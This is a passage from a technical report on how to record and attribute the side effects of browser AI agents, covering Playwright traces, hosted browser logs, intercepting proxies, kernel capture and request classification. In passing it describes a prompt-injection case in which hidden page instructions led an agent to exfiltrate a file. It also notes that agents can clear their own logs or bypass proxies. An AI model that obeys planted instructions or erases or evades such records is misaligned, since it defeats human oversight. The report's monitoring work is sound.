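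BiDi has similar limits. Under the draft, the browser doesn't keep a body larger than the collector's maximum, and it deletes the oldest bodies first when its total allowance runs out. Mozilla's code sets Firefox's default allowance to 200 million bytes. Images and scripts can use much of it in a long session, so the recorder should save each important body promptly. After a redirect, BiDi keeps only the final response body, and no setting changes this.

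### Other tabs, late starts and crashes

Developer tools normally record only the tab they were opened in. A click on "Pay" may open a bank's window, which then sends the payment request. Chrome can open the tools automatically for these pop-ups. In the DevTools Protocol, the equivalent command is `Target.setAutoAttach`, which can also pause a new tab until the recorder is ready, so that the recorder doesn't miss the first requests. The command also matters for payment forms that a shop embeds from another company's site, since Chrome usually runs these in a separate process. Playwright records every tab in a context, but a second context needs its own recording.

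No setting recovers traffic from before recording began, so for ordinary sessions the recorder should start before the agent's first page loads. Net-export can start even earlier, when the browser launches, with the option `--log-net-log`. BiDi needs its data collector in place before a request goes out, because the browser copies only the bodies that a collector is set up to collect.

Firefox can export HAR files automatically, but Mozilla's *HAR* describes this export as running when a page has loaded. An agent usually clicks after that, so the export is a poor way to record what its clicks do.

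A crash does the most damage to tools that write their file at the end. Playwright finalises its HAR file when recording stops, so if the program crashes before then, there may be no usable file even for the requests that completed normally. A recorder that writes each protocol event to disk as it arrives should lose only the last few. Net-export also writes as it goes, but closing its tab stops the logging, and setting a maximum file size makes it keep only the most recent traffic. In a session of several hours, Chrome might overwrite the record of the refund.

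These gaps make a missing request hard to interpret. If the log has no refund POST, the agent may not have clicked the button, or the request may have left through a worker, another tab or a WebSocket. Testers can narrow this down by first trying the recorder on their own page, which would send a POST, a WebSocket message, a request from a service worker and a last message on closing, each with a known value. If a value is missing from the finished file, the recorder would also miss that kind of traffic in the agent's session.

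## What do browser automation traces add?

When a network log has no refund POST, an investigator first needs to know whether the agent clicked "Refund", which the log doesn't record. An automation trace is the timed record that a browser-driving tool keeps of its own actions, including clicks, and the page's reactions. It may show that the click landed on a neighbouring button, or that the page's script failed before sending a request. Playwright's trace is useful here because it puts the clicks and the network traffic in one file.

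### What Playwright stores for each action

Playwright records a click as several lines in the trace, all with the same call ID. Playwright's own code for reading traces uses this ID to join the lines. A `before` line gives the start time, the method and its arguments, including the selector for the target element. An `input` line gives the coordinates of the click. `log` lines describe what Playwright did during the call, such as scrolling the element into view and waiting for it to stop moving. An `after` line gives the end time and any result or error.

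Playwright can also take snapshots of the page before an action, at the moment of input and after the action. Each snapshot is a copy of the page's elements, so an analyst can inspect a button's label or the text in a field. According to Playwright's *Trace viewer*, the middle snapshot highlights the clicked element and the exact position of the click.

An agent that works from screenshots usually sends only coordinates, so its `before` line has an x and a y instead of a selector. The analyst has to work out from the snapshot which element was at that point.

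Renken (2026), in *Reading Playwright Traces When Browser Automation Fails*, lists the contents of a 5.1 MB trace from one run:

| Part of the zip file | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `trace.trace` | 1.2 MB | Actions, page errors and console messages, one JSON object per line |
| `trace.network` | 388 KB | Requests and responses, in a form close to HAR |
| `trace.stacks` | 104 KB | The places in the controlling program that made each call |
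| `resources/` | About 3.4 MB | 276 screenshots, 40 page snapshots, 41 source files and one HTML file |

The resources folder can also hold response bodies, according to Playwright's *Tracing*, so a trace of the refund should include the number rf_88.

Renken uses the action lines to find clicks that "succeeded" on the wrong element, and text entries that Playwright reported as successful although the page never changed. The trace also records errors in the page's own scripts, which don't reach the logs of the program driving the browser. In one of Renken's traces, the browser blocked a form's script from setting a cookie. The script stopped, the form never appeared, and the driving program could log only a generic error such as "element not found". A script error just after a click on "Refund" would be a good explanation for a missing POST.

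Renken's advice is for debugging failures and needs changing to find side effects. The sample script for the network file prints only responses with a status of 400 or above, so it would skip the refund, which returned 202.

### The refund as a trace

A shortened trace of the click on order 1042 might contain these lines, the last of them from the network file:

```json
{"type":"before","callId":"call@41","startTime":188150,"class":"Frame","method":"click","params":{"selector":"role=button[name='Refund']"},"beforeSnapshot":"before@call@41"}
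{"type":"input","callId":"call@41","point":{"x":912,"y":344},"inputSnapshot":"input@call@41"}
{"type":"log","callId":"call@41","time":188200,"message":"performing click action"}
{"type":"after","callId":"call@41","endTime":188230,"afterSnapshot":"after@call@41"}
{"type":"resource-snapshot","snapshot":{"_monotonicTime":188260,"request":{"method":"POST","url":"https://shop.example/api/orders/1042/refund"},"response":{"status":202}}}
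```

The times are in milliseconds on a clock that only runs forwards. The first line of a trace gives one reading of this clock with the matching date and time, so an analyst can convert the rest. Suppose the clock read 1,000 at 14:00:00. The action started at 188,150, which is 187.150 seconds later, at 14:03:07.150. Playwright spent 50 milliseconds finding the button and checking that it was ready, then clicked at 14:03:07.200.

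The refund request has a time on the same clock but no call ID. Nothing in these lines states that call 41 caused it.

### How the viewer matches requests to actions

In Playwright's viewer, double-clicking an action limits the network list to requests "made during that action". The documentation describes this as a filter on the action's time range and mentions no other criterion. Other tools also keep network requests separate from actions. playwright-rs' *Crate playwright_rs_trace*, a guide to a trace-reading program, describes network entries as independent of actions and advises users who want a single timeline to sort the two together. skills.sh's *Playwright Trace CLI* gives a command for looking up an action by its ID, but lists requests from all actions in a separate view.

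The refund click ended at 188,230 and the POST it caused started 30 milliseconds later, so double-clicking the action would filter out that request. An analyst can widen the range with a slider, but a range that runs to the agent's next action may also include the autosave POST at 188,900. When an action is slow, such as when Playwright waits 20 seconds for a button to become clickable, the filter will show every background request made during the wait.

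Entries in the network file, like those in a HAR file, may need sorting by time. Playwright's *cherry-pick(microsoft#24145): fix(snapshots): match resources by method*, a fix to its snapshot code, notes that entries were in the order Playwright had retrieved the response bodies. A slow purchase request could therefore appear after a quick analytics request that the page sent later.

### What the snapshots miss

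Playwright takes the "after" snapshot when the action ends, which for a click can be before the server has replied. In the example, the snapshot would show a grey button at 14:03:07.230, before the page had sent the refund request. If the page later showed an error, the analyst would have to look for it in the next action's snapshot or in the screenshots that Playwright takes throughout the session. A message that appeared and vanished between two actions might be only in the screenshots.

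When an action lacks a "before" or "after" snapshot, the viewer substitutes another, following rules set out in Playwright's *chore*, a 2025 change to the viewer's code. For a missing "before" snapshot, the viewer uses the latest "after" snapshot from an action that had already finished. For a missing "after" snapshot, it uses one from another action that ended within the same period or, if there is none, shows the "before" snapshot again. An analyst could take the two identical views as evidence that the action changed nothing. The `before` and `after` lines in the trace show whether an action had its own snapshots.

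The viewer also rebuilds the page from saved parts, and the result can differ from what was on screen. *fix(tracing): workaround chromium scrollTop slowness (#14114)* (Gozman, 2022) saves time by recording scroll positions only for elements that contain the action's target. Gozman judged the result good enough for inspecting the action, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent saw. A warning in a separate scrolling panel might be visible in the snapshot and hidden in the real session, or the reverse. The best evidence of what the agent saw is the image or text that the harness gave to the model, which the trace doesn't identify.

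Snapshots don't record changes outside the page's elements, so they would not include the 40 dollars, the customer's email or a draft in local storage.

### What hosted browsers record

Many companies run their agents in browsers rented from a hosting service. The service often keeps its own record of each session, and in late 2026 the documentation of three such services described quite different records.

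Cloudflare's Browser Run has a live view that shows the page, its console and its network requests during a session. Customers can also turn on recording to replay sessions later. Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* says these recordings contain the state of the page, but doesn't list network requests. Someone watching live could have seen the refund POST, but a person who opened the recording the next day might find only the grey button.

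Browserbase records more by default. According to Browserbase's *Observability*, it records a video of up to ten browser tabs for every session, and a timeline that includes input events, network requests and responses. Customers can download the events through an API. A separate tab shows the steps of agents built with Stagehand, a browser automation framework, with how long each step took and what it returned.

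According to AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser*, the service can record page changes, user actions, console logs and network events. Only custom browsers offer recording, so a customer who picks the ready-made browser for a quick start will not have it.

| Service | Request and response bodies | Link between agent steps and requests | How long records last |
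|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Browser Run | Not mentioned for recordings | A session ID for the whole recording | No period given |
| Browserbase | Not specified | One timeline for input and network events, but no stated link to Stagehand's steps | Until the expiry date shown for each session |
| AWS AgentCore Browser | Not specified in the overview | User actions and network events in one recording, but no step identifier in the overview | Up to the customer, who stores them in an S3 bucket |

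Browserbase takes its network log from the DevTools Protocol's network events, which leave out response bodies. Unless Browserbase fetches those separately, its log would include the refund's 202 status code but not the number rf_88.

Customers who need request and response bodies can record their own Playwright trace, since Playwright can connect to both Browserbase and AgentCore. They should check where the file is saved. Browserbase warns that HAR files made with Playwright's `routeFromHAR` stay on the remote machine, and recommends using a trace to get network data onto the customer's machine.

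If an agent doesn't use Playwright, a separate recorder can attach to the browser. skills.sh's *Browser Trace* (2026) describes a tool that connects a second, read-only client to a running session. It saves the stream of DevTools events, takes periodic screenshots and page copies, and matches them to the events by timestamp. However, Chrome doesn't pass one client's commands on to another, so this recorder may capture the refund POST but miss the command that clicked the button. The software running the agent still has to log the agent's clicks.

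### Three records of one click

An investigator may end up with three records of the refund. The harness keeps a message log of what the model saw and chose, Playwright keeps its trace, and a recorder may have saved the original DevTools events. Each has its own numbering and its own clock:

| Record | Identifier | Time in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's message log | Step 7 | 14:03:07.550 |
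| Playwright trace | call@41 | 188,150 milliseconds |
| DevTools events | Request 9124.57 | 5210.400 seconds |

The first two rows refer to the start of the click and the third to the refund request. The message log's time is later than expected because, in this example, the harness runs on a computer whose clock is 400 milliseconds fast. By that clock, the agent started step 7 at 14:03:07.550, after the refund POST at 14:03:07.260 and before the autosave POST at 14:03:07.900. An analyst who trusted these times would wrongly rule out the refund and attribute the autosave to the click.

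One solution is to find an event that appears in both records and calculate the difference between their clocks. The refund POST is at 188.260 seconds in the Playwright trace and at 5210.400 seconds in the DevTools events, so the difference is 5022.140 seconds. Subtracting this from any other DevTools time gives the time on Playwright's clock. For example, the autosave POST is at 5211.040 seconds in the DevTools events, which is 188.900 seconds on Playwright's clock. The event used for matching should happen only once, because a request that the page repeats every second is easy to match with the wrong copy. The calculated difference also includes any delay between the browser and Playwright, which is likely to be larger when they run on different machines.

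Step numbers don't match call numbers either. A harness may make four Playwright calls in one step, to take a screenshot, scroll, click and take another screenshot. If a click fails and the harness retries it, the trace will show two clicks for one decision by the model. Matching the two lists by position will soon pair the wrong entries.

### The minimum to write at each step

The harness is the only program that knows both what the model chose and what it asked Playwright to do, so it has to record the link. For the refund, a sufficient entry might be:

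```json
{
  "run": "run_31",
  "browser_session": "bs_204",
  "step": 7,
  "model_call": "tc_19",
  "observation": "step_7_input.png",
  "action": "click",
  "target": "button 'Refund', order 1042",
  "tab": "tab_2",
  "trace_group": "run_31/step_7",
  "started": "2026-12-03T14:03:07.550Z",
  "started_driver_ms": 188150,
  "ended_driver_ms": 188230,
  "result": "ok"
}
```

The `trace_group` field is the main link between the agent's steps and the browser calls in the trace. Playwright lets a program open a named group in the trace, perform some actions and close the group. If the harness opens a group named after step 7, every call inside it will have that group as its parent. The analyst can then go from the model's decision to the resulting click without comparing timestamps, and retries will appear under the right step.

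The driver times place the step on the same clock as the requests in the trace. The harness's own time is off by 400 milliseconds here, but the analyst can detect and correct the error because the entry also records the driver's time. Comparing the two times at each step also shows whether a clock drifts during a long session. The `browser_session` field identifies the hosting service's recording, which someone may need to download before it expires. The `observation` field identifies the screenshot that the model received.

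The harness should write the first part of the entry before it sends the click, then add the end time and result afterwards. If it waits until the step is over, a crash after the click could leave a refund with no logged step. Playwright's separate `before` and `after` lines serve the same purpose if they reach the disk in time. Renken's traces became files only when the browser closed, but Playwright writes the trace as it goes when an agent starts it through Playwright's MCP server, which gives AI models browser functions as tools.

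That convenience also gives the agent control over its own recording, because it can call the tools that start and stop the trace. OpenClaw's *Browser agent tools* describes a similar setup where the agent can read the collected network log and then clear it. By default the agent receives at most the latest 50 entries, but clearing the log deletes every entry, including those the agent never received. An agent that checks its last few requests and then clears the log could accidentally erase the record of the refund POST. The harness should therefore start the recording itself and copy each entry to a place the agent's tools can't reach.

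## When is a proxy needed, and what can it see?

An intercepting proxy is a program between the browser and the server that decrypts each message, saves a copy and forwards it. Its record is kept outside the browser, so an agent can't erase it with a browser tool. If an agent works in a single Chrome window under Playwright, the browser's own log usually gives more detail for less effort. A proxy is worth setting up when the agent can interfere with that log, or when it also uses other browsers and command-line tools.

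### How a proxy reads encrypted traffic

Nearly all websites encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind the "s" in "https", so copying the data as it crosses the network reveals little. *A Hybrid Security Framework for Mini-Programs* (2026), which compares capture tools for small apps inside WeChat, reports that the packet recorder Wireshark captured mainly domain names and ciphertext.

An ordinary web proxy can't read the traffic either. For an encrypted site, the browser sends the proxy a CONNECT request to open a channel to the server. The browser and server then encrypt everything they exchange through that channel. For the refund on order 1042, an ordinary proxy's log would contain the name shop.example, but not the order number or the amount.

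mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy, gets around this by acting as the server towards the browser and as the browser towards the server. Browsers normally prevent such impersonation by requiring each site to present a certificate signed by an authority they trust. mitmproxy therefore creates its own certificate authority the first time it runs, and the tester adds this authority to the browser's trusted list. Otherwise, as Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, Chrome can show a warning or an error page.

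Applied to the refund, the exchange that mitmproxy's documentation describes would go like this:

1. The browser asks the proxy for a connection to shop.example.
2. The proxy replies that the connection is ready, although it hasn't contacted the shop yet.
3. The browser begins to set up encryption and includes the name shop.example in its opening message.
4. The proxy puts the browser on hold and opens its own encrypted connection to the shop.
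5. The shop sends its real certificate, from which the proxy copies the site names.
6. The proxy makes a new certificate with those names, signs it with its own authority and presents it to the browser.
7. The browser accepts the certificate and sends the refund POST.
8. The proxy decrypts the POST, encrypts it again for the shop and sends it on.

The response returns the same way. Between the two connections, the proxy has all the data unencrypted, including the 40 dollars, the 202 status and the number rf_88. It can save complete HTTP conversations, according to mitmproxy's *Introduction*, and it handles WebSocket messages.

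Some servers ask the browser for a certificate as a form of login. The proxy can't reuse the browser's certificate without its private key, so the tester has to give mitmproxy copies of both, as mitmproxy's *About Certificates* explains. Command-line tools need their own settings before they trust the proxy. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* lists five environment variables for this and warns that leaving one out will cause encryption errors in some program.

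### What the proxy adds to the browser's log

A proxy can record an agent's traffic even when the agent switches tools during a task. *IPI-proxy* (2026), a system for testing web agents against planted instructions, uses mitmproxy because the same configuration works whether the agent fetches a page through Playwright, its own HTTP client or a separate retrieval tool.

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, put mitmproxy between three agents and the websites they used, to test how the agents coped with simulated faults. Two of the agents drove their browsers with Playwright and the third with Selenium, another automation library. The researchers didn't have to change any agent's code. Their proxy could also capture the agents' calls to the AI models behind them. In the refund example, such a record would contain both the model's instruction to click and the POST that followed, timed by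 one clock, which would avoid the 400-millisecond error in the harness's log.

The proxy is a separate process, so its record survives a browser crash. In simedw's production system, one mitmproxy process serves many sandboxes (isolated environments in which agents run) and keeps running as they start and stop. The proxy also receives requests that a recorder attached to one tab can miss, such as those from service workers, pop-up windows and closing pages, provided the browser routes them through it. If the agent uploads the wrong contract, the proxy's record includes the file, which Chrome's `getRequestPostData` command leaves out.

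The two logs can also correct each other. An entry in the proxy's log shows that a request left the browser, which Chrome's `requestWillBeSent` event can't prove. If the connection between the browser and the proxy then breaks, the browser records a failure, but the proxy may still have the shop's reply with the refund number.

### What it loses

The refund POST and the autosave POST look much alike in the proxy's log because both come from the same browser, go to the same shop and contain the same login cookie. The proxy doesn't receive the browser's information about which tab or script sent a request, and it has no record of the click. So an analyst has to match requests to clicks by time, unless the harness has added a step label to the request headers.

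The Referer header often gives the address of the page that sent the request, though two tabs showing the same order list would send the same address. If each agent logs in separately, the cookies show which agent's session a request belongs to.

A proxy can also change what it records. Kara and colleagues' proxy deliberately delayed some pages and replaced others with errors. simedw's proxy gives agents placeholder passwords and replaces them with the real ones in outgoing requests. An investigator needs to know whether such a proxy logs requests before the swap, as the agent's software sent them, or afterwards, as the server received them.

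Even a proxy that only records can affect timing. According to mitmproxy's *Protocols*, the program ignores the priorities browsers attach to HTTP/2 requests, which may change the order in which messages go out. Kara and colleagues included runs with the proxy but no faults to separate the effect of the faults from that of the proxy.

### Traffic the proxy can't read

Some programs accept only particular certificates for a given server, which is called certificate pinning, so they reject the proxy's certificate. The tester can then modify the program or set mitmproxy to pass those connections through without reading them. Pinning rarely matters in desktop Chrome. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that Chrome skips its pinning check when a certificate comes from an authority that the user or an administrator installed. The problem is more likely with other programs the agent opens,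 such as a desktop app.

HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, causes a different problem because it runs over QUIC, which sends data as UDP packets instead of through the TCP connections that older versions use. This seldom matters when the tester sets a proxy in Chrome's settings, because the CONNECT channel runs over TCP, but it does matter when the tester redirects traffic without changing the browser's settings. Jain and Hils (2024) found in *Mitmproxy 11* that Chrome doesn't trust user-added certificate authorities for QUIC and falls back to HTTP/2, which mitmproxy can read. Firefox has no such restriction. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) reports blocking UDP traffic on port 443, which QUIC normally uses, so that programs couldn't avoid being recorded.

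A newer privacy feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the site name that the browser sends in step 3. Without the name, mitmproxy may be unable to make a matching certificate. Jain and Hils solve this by removing the feature's keys from the DNS answers that pass through mitmproxy, so the browser sends the name unencrypted.

A page's script can also encrypt a message before the browser puts it into a request, as some secure email and chat services do. The proxy removes only the TLS layer, so its log has the address, the time and the size of the message, but the text stays unreadable. The text is also unreadable in the browser's network log. To recover what the agent wrote, an investigator needs the typed text from the automation trace or a snapshot of the page.

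### Traffic that goes around the proxy

Testers often run a copy of a website on the same machine as the browser, under the name localhost. Chromium's *Proxy support in Chrome* lists localhost among the addresses that Chrome contacts directly, whatever proxy the user has set. A test on such a site could produce an empty proxy log even though the agent issued refunds. Adding the rule `<-loopback>` to Chrome's manual proxy settings makes Chrome send this traffic to the proxy.

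Chrome's list of proxies can also include a direct connection as a fallback. If Chrome then fails to reach the proxy, it connects directly and moves the proxy to the end of the list for five minutes. Even if the proxy restarts within seconds, the agent could make several purchases during those five minutes that the proxy never records. Without the fallback, requests fail while the proxy is down, so none go through unrecorded.

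Other traffic may bypass the proxy settings. *using proxy for non-http traffic*, an undated post to a Chromium discussion group, names both some extension connections and WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls and direct data connections.

A proxy setting works only if each program follows it. An agent that can run commands may change the setting or start a program that connects directly, perhaps just because the proxy caused an error. To make the record complete, the tester has to set network rules that let the agent's machine send data only to the proxy. A program that ignores the setting then can't connect. simedw's firewall also logs some of these attempts, but it drops UDP traffic without logging it.

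Willison's *httpjail* (2025) describes a tool that combines both measures. It gives the proxy's address to programs that respect proxy settings, and on Linux it can add rules that block other network access. According to Coder's *TLS Interception*, only the confined program trusts the tool's certificates, which limits the risk of adding a new certificate authority.

mitmproxy has a gentler method for testers who don't want to block anything. Its local capture mode intercepts chosen programs, by name or process number, without their cooperation. On Linux, as mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* warns, this fails for programs in containers unless they share the host machine's network.

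All of these measures, like the browser's own log, require control over the machine that runs the browser, so a proxy on Fowler's home network would not have recorded Operator's egg order.

### Recording in the operating system

Recording inside the operating system avoids rerouting traffic. On Linux, eBPF lets small programs run in the kernel, the core of the system, without modifying it. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) rates eBPF the most promising of the capture methods it compares and the only one that fully meets its standards for efficiency, visibility and safety.

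*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder built on eBPF. One set of probes attaches to the functions that programs call to encrypt and decrypt data, and copies the text before encryption or after decryption. Another set records kernel events, such as a program starting, opening a file or making a connection. The recorder then links an AI model's response to the events that follow it, based on which process started which, whether an event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name or command in the response reappears in the event.

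In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, from the page fetch to the file transfer, and condensed 521 events to 37.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much longer the coding agent Claude Code took with AgentSight running. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, repeated the measurement on similar tasks and added their own recorder:

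| Task | AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | AgentLoupe (Bao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's average overhead was 2.9% in both experiments, but the match is partly luck. Each figure comes from three or five runs, and the 4.9% amounts to 1.1 seconds, a difference that waiting for the model can easily cause. None of the tasks was a browser session, so the overhead of recording a busy shopping site is still unknown.

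A browser is also harder to record this way. By default, AgentSight looks for a shared encryption library, but Chrome has one built in, so the tester has to direct the probes to the right functions. According to the project's current documentation (eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*), the probes don't work for Cursor and similar coding apps, which are built on Chromium's code. Even with working probes, the process tree would show little about which tab sent a request, because Chrome handles the network traffic of all its tabs in one process. If the agent connects to a Chrome window that was already open, the browser won't be in the agent's process tree.

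AgentLoupe addresses effects that come long after the agent's action. It labels each file the agent writes and passes the label on to any program that later opens the file. In a test, an agent scheduled a script that ran an hour later, and the label linked it to the original request. A draft saved in the browser that a page sends days later poses a similar problem. But Chrome keeps many sites' local storage in the same database, so a label on the database's files would probably attach to unrelated activity as well. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often their labels spread too far.

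Kernel events alone reveal little about web traffic. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. Their system, which checks coding agents' actions before they take effect, therefore uses mitmproxy for web requests and the kernel for everything else. The same combination would suit a browser agent that also handles files. If the agent clicked "Export" and the page assembled the file itself, the proxy would record nothing, but the kernel events would include a new file in the download folder.

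### Four places to record

A browser extension can record requests too. Chrome identifies the tab that sent each one, and the extension can log clicks by adding a script to the page. However, the extension works only in the browser where the tester installed it, and Chrome's ordinary request events don't include response bodies.

| | Browser log | Extension | Intercepting proxy | System-level capture |
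|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address and posted data | Yes | Yes, usually without uploaded files | Yes | Only with working probes on the browser's encryption functions |
| Response body | Yes, if the recorder fetches it in time | Not from ordinary request events | Yes | Only with the same probes |
| Tab | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Script that sent the request | Often | No | No | No |
| Click | Only with an automation trace | Yes, with a script in the page | No | No |
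| Other browsers and programs | No | No | Yes, if their traffic goes through it | Yes, on the same machine |
| Files that the page assembles and saves | No | Name and location | No | Yes |
| Messages that the page encrypts itself | Unreadable | Readable only from the page | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| Recording continues if the browser crashes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

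## Which recorded requests changed something?

Most of what these recorders save has no bearing on what the agent changed. *ClawBench*, a benchmark of everyday tasks on live websites, includes recordings of people ordering food, applying for jobs and doing similar tasks. They took a median of 266 seconds per task, and the browser sent a median of 777 requests. A single request near the end submitted the order or application. An investigator has to find that request and any others that changed something.

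### What the method indicates

The quickest way to start sorting the recorded requests is by method. RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, classifies GET and HEAD as safe, meaning that they are intended only for reading. (A HEAD request fetches the headers of a response without its body.) POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE are not safe, so any of them may change something on the server.

Safety in this sense describes only what the browser requests, and the server may do more. A server can add each GET to its access log, or charge an advertiser for it, without breaking the standard. The standard makes developers responsible for keeping real changes out of GET requests, but browsers cannot check whether developers have done so.

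The rule flags far too many requests that use unsafe methods. ClawBench audited 1,224 agent runs and classified 177,687 POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests, about 145 per run, excluding those that would have completed a task.

| Kind of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Tracking and advertising by other companies | 57.1% |
| Checks by content delivery networks, and reads sent by POST | 41.5% |
| Login and authentication | 0.7% |
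| Shopping cart and session state | 0.2% |
| Form validation | 0.2% |
| Requests containing a word such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% |

The researchers inspected the last group, 464 requests, by hand and found draft checkouts, set-up messages for payment forms and previews of price quotes. None committed the user to anything irreversible.

The audit looked for irreversible steps, so its harmless groups include requests that changed something, such as the contents of a cart. The hand inspection also covered only requests containing a word that hinted at their purpose. A purchase sent to an address like `/api/v2/run`, with a body no more descriptive, could be in one of the larger groups.

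### Reads sent by POST and changes sent by GET

Developers often send searches by POST because the filters are too long for a URL, or because they want to keep the search terms out of server logs. On a back-office site, each filter change on the order list may trigger another POST that changes no data.

The opposite case, a GET request that changes something, is more dangerous. Links that confirm an email address, end a subscription or log the user out often use GET. Some older sites also have links such as `/orders/1042/cancel?confirm=yes`. An agent that opens this link to see where it leads cancels the order, and an analyst who sorts requests by method alone will group the cancellation with requests for images and style sheets.

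A GET request can also leak data. If planted instructions make an agent open an attacker's URL with the user's email address added to the end, the attacker gets the email address even though nothing in the user's accounts changes.

The recorded method can also differ from the one the application acts on. An ordinary HTML form can send only GET or POST. Ruby on Rails, the web framework behind GitLab, works around this limit with a hidden field named `_method`. When its value is "delete", the application performs a deletion even though the log shows a POST.

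### Several operations at one address

Many sites use GraphQL, a query language for requesting data or changes. These sites usually send every operation by POST to the same address, so reads and changes have to be told apart by the request body. The operation in the body begins with the word `query` for a read and `mutation` for a change.

A page can also batch several operations into one request. If the invented shop used GraphQL, the body of a single POST might be:

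```json
[
  {
    "operationName": "OrderList",
    "query": "query OrderList { orders { id total } }"
  },
  {
    "operationName": "IssueRefund",
    "query": "mutation IssueRefund($order: ID!, $amount: Int!) { refund(order: $order, amount: $amount) { id } }",
    "variables": { "order": "1042", "amount": 40 }
  }
]
```

A page could send two GraphQL operations in one request, the first to reload the order list and the second to refund 40 dollars. The HAR file would have one entry for the request, with an address ending in `/graphql`. An analyst who read only the start of the request body would mistake the whole request for a read.

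Some sites shorten their messages with persisted queries. The developers store the text of each operation on the server, and the page sends a short code in its place. The log then lacks the word `mutation`, and the operation's name, if the page sends one, may be the only clue to whether the request changed anything. An analyst can sometimes find the code and the full text together in the page's scripts.

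Requests on sites without GraphQL can be just as hard to interpret. On the webmail service Purelymail, a body field named `_action` helps identify the operation. Its value is `send` for an outgoing message, but `plugin.managesieve-save` for both an out-of-office reply and a new mail filter. Telling those two apart requires reading more of the body.

Binary bodies are even harder to interpret. Protocol Buffers, a common binary format, replaces field names with numbers. A decoded refund might read "1: 1042, 2: 4000", and without the developers' definitions an analyst can only guess that field 2 is an amount in cents. Decoding also requires the original bytes, which Chrome's HAR export can garble.

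Meng and colleagues left WebSocket traffic out of CELLMATE for a related reason. The messages often describe small edits in an application-specific format. For example, a shared document might send the equivalent of "insert three characters at position 214". To tell which sentence changed, an analyst would need the document as it stood just before the edit.

### Sorting a log

These exceptions suggest the following procedure:

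1. Split each batched request into one row per operation. Give redirects and WebSocket messages rows of their own.
2. Note where each request went: to the site, to a company that works for it, such as a payment provider, or to an analytics or advertising company.
3. Make a first guess from the method, using the value of any `_method` field in place of the recorded one.
4. For POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, read the body. Look for the type and name of the operation, the record it concerns and any amounts.
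5. For GET, search the address for words such as "delete", "confirm" and "unsubscribe", for one-time codes and for private data.
6. Record the same page for a few minutes while nobody clicks. Requests that also appear in this idle recording are probably background requests, though some of them, like an autosave, still change state.
7. If a request is still unclear, repeat the action on a test record and compare the site's data before and after. Where that isn't possible, label the request "unknown".

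Suppose the log around the refund on order 1042 contains seven requests:

| Time | Request | Guess from the method | After reading the address and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:05.900 | GET `/orders?status=paid` | Read | Read: loads the order list |
| 14:03:07.260 | POST `/api/orders/1042/refund` | Possible change | Change: requests a refund of 40 dollars |
| 14:03:07.290 | POST to `metrics.example/collect` | Possible change | Reports the click to an analytics company |
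| 14:03:07.900 | POST `/api/drafts/17` | Possible change | Change: autosaves a half-written note |
| 14:03:08.150 | POST `/api/orders/search` | Possible change | Read: reloads the filtered list |
| 14:03:08.400 | GET `/notices/77/dismiss` | Read | Change: removes a notice for the staff |
| 14:03:08.700 | POST `/rpc`, binary body | Possible change | Unknown |

An analyst who checked only the request methods would investigate five requests and miss the dismissed notice. The addresses and bodies show that three requests were meant to change the shop's data, and of those only the refund moves money.

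The analytics message had no effect on the order, but it is worth keeping because such messages often include the label of the button that the user pressed, which may help if the automation trace is missing. The shop's staff need to test whether the binary request changed anything. They can repeat the refund on a test order and, if the same request appears, compare the database before and after it.

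Even a correct label doesn't show whether the shop carried out the request.

### Maps that websites publish

An outsider who sorts requests this way is guessing at what a site's developers already know. Meng and colleagues propose that the developers publish it. In their design, each website has an agent sitemap, a file at a standard address that pairs HTTP messages with the actions they perform. Their example for Amazon includes these entries:

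| Request | Action |
|---|---|
| GET `/gp/cart/view.html*` | ViewCart |
| POST `/cart*` | UpdateCart |
| POST `/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | PlaceOrder |

An asterisk stands for any text. Each entry also has a plain-language description and can list values that matter for security, along with where to find them. For PlaceOrder, CELLMATE reads the order total from the checkout page because it appears only there. Someone investigating a purchase afterwards could therefore tell from the recorded POST that the agent placed an order, but would need a page snapshot or some other record to find the price.

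CELLMATE uses the map to stop unwanted actions as they happen. An AI model selects rules that fit the user's task, such as "allow purchases up to 50 dollars", and the user confirms them. A browser extension compares each request with the rules. It can also count requests, because an agent could check out two 49-dollar carts and each would be within a 50-dollar limit. An analyst should count requests too, since each entry for a repeated purchase looks normal on its own.

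To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that carried out attacks on GitLab, such as deleting projects and adding an attacker's SSH key. The scripts acted directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the agent. The extension blocked all 12. Across 11 page visits, the extension increased the total time from 13.93 seconds to 14.94 with a map of 100 entries, and to 16.02 with 300.

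The test covers one website, GitLab, and the researchers wrote the map of 51 project operations themselves. Most of the information they needed came from GitLab's routes, the list that connects each address to the code behind it, which they could read because GitLab's code is public. Outsiders could not do the same for a website whose code is private, such as a bank's.

Maps also go out of date when a site changes. If an action is missing from the map, CELLMATE leaves the user no better protected than before. A logged request that isn't on the map is unknown, and treating it as harmless would be a mistake.

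### Does every side effect send a request?

Drafts in local storage and files that the page assembles itself are exceptions to CELLMATE's premise that every side effect involves contact with the server. When the server starts effects later, there is a request, but it doesn't describe everything that follows from it.

| GUI action | Does the browser send a request? | What a map could identify |
|---|---|---|
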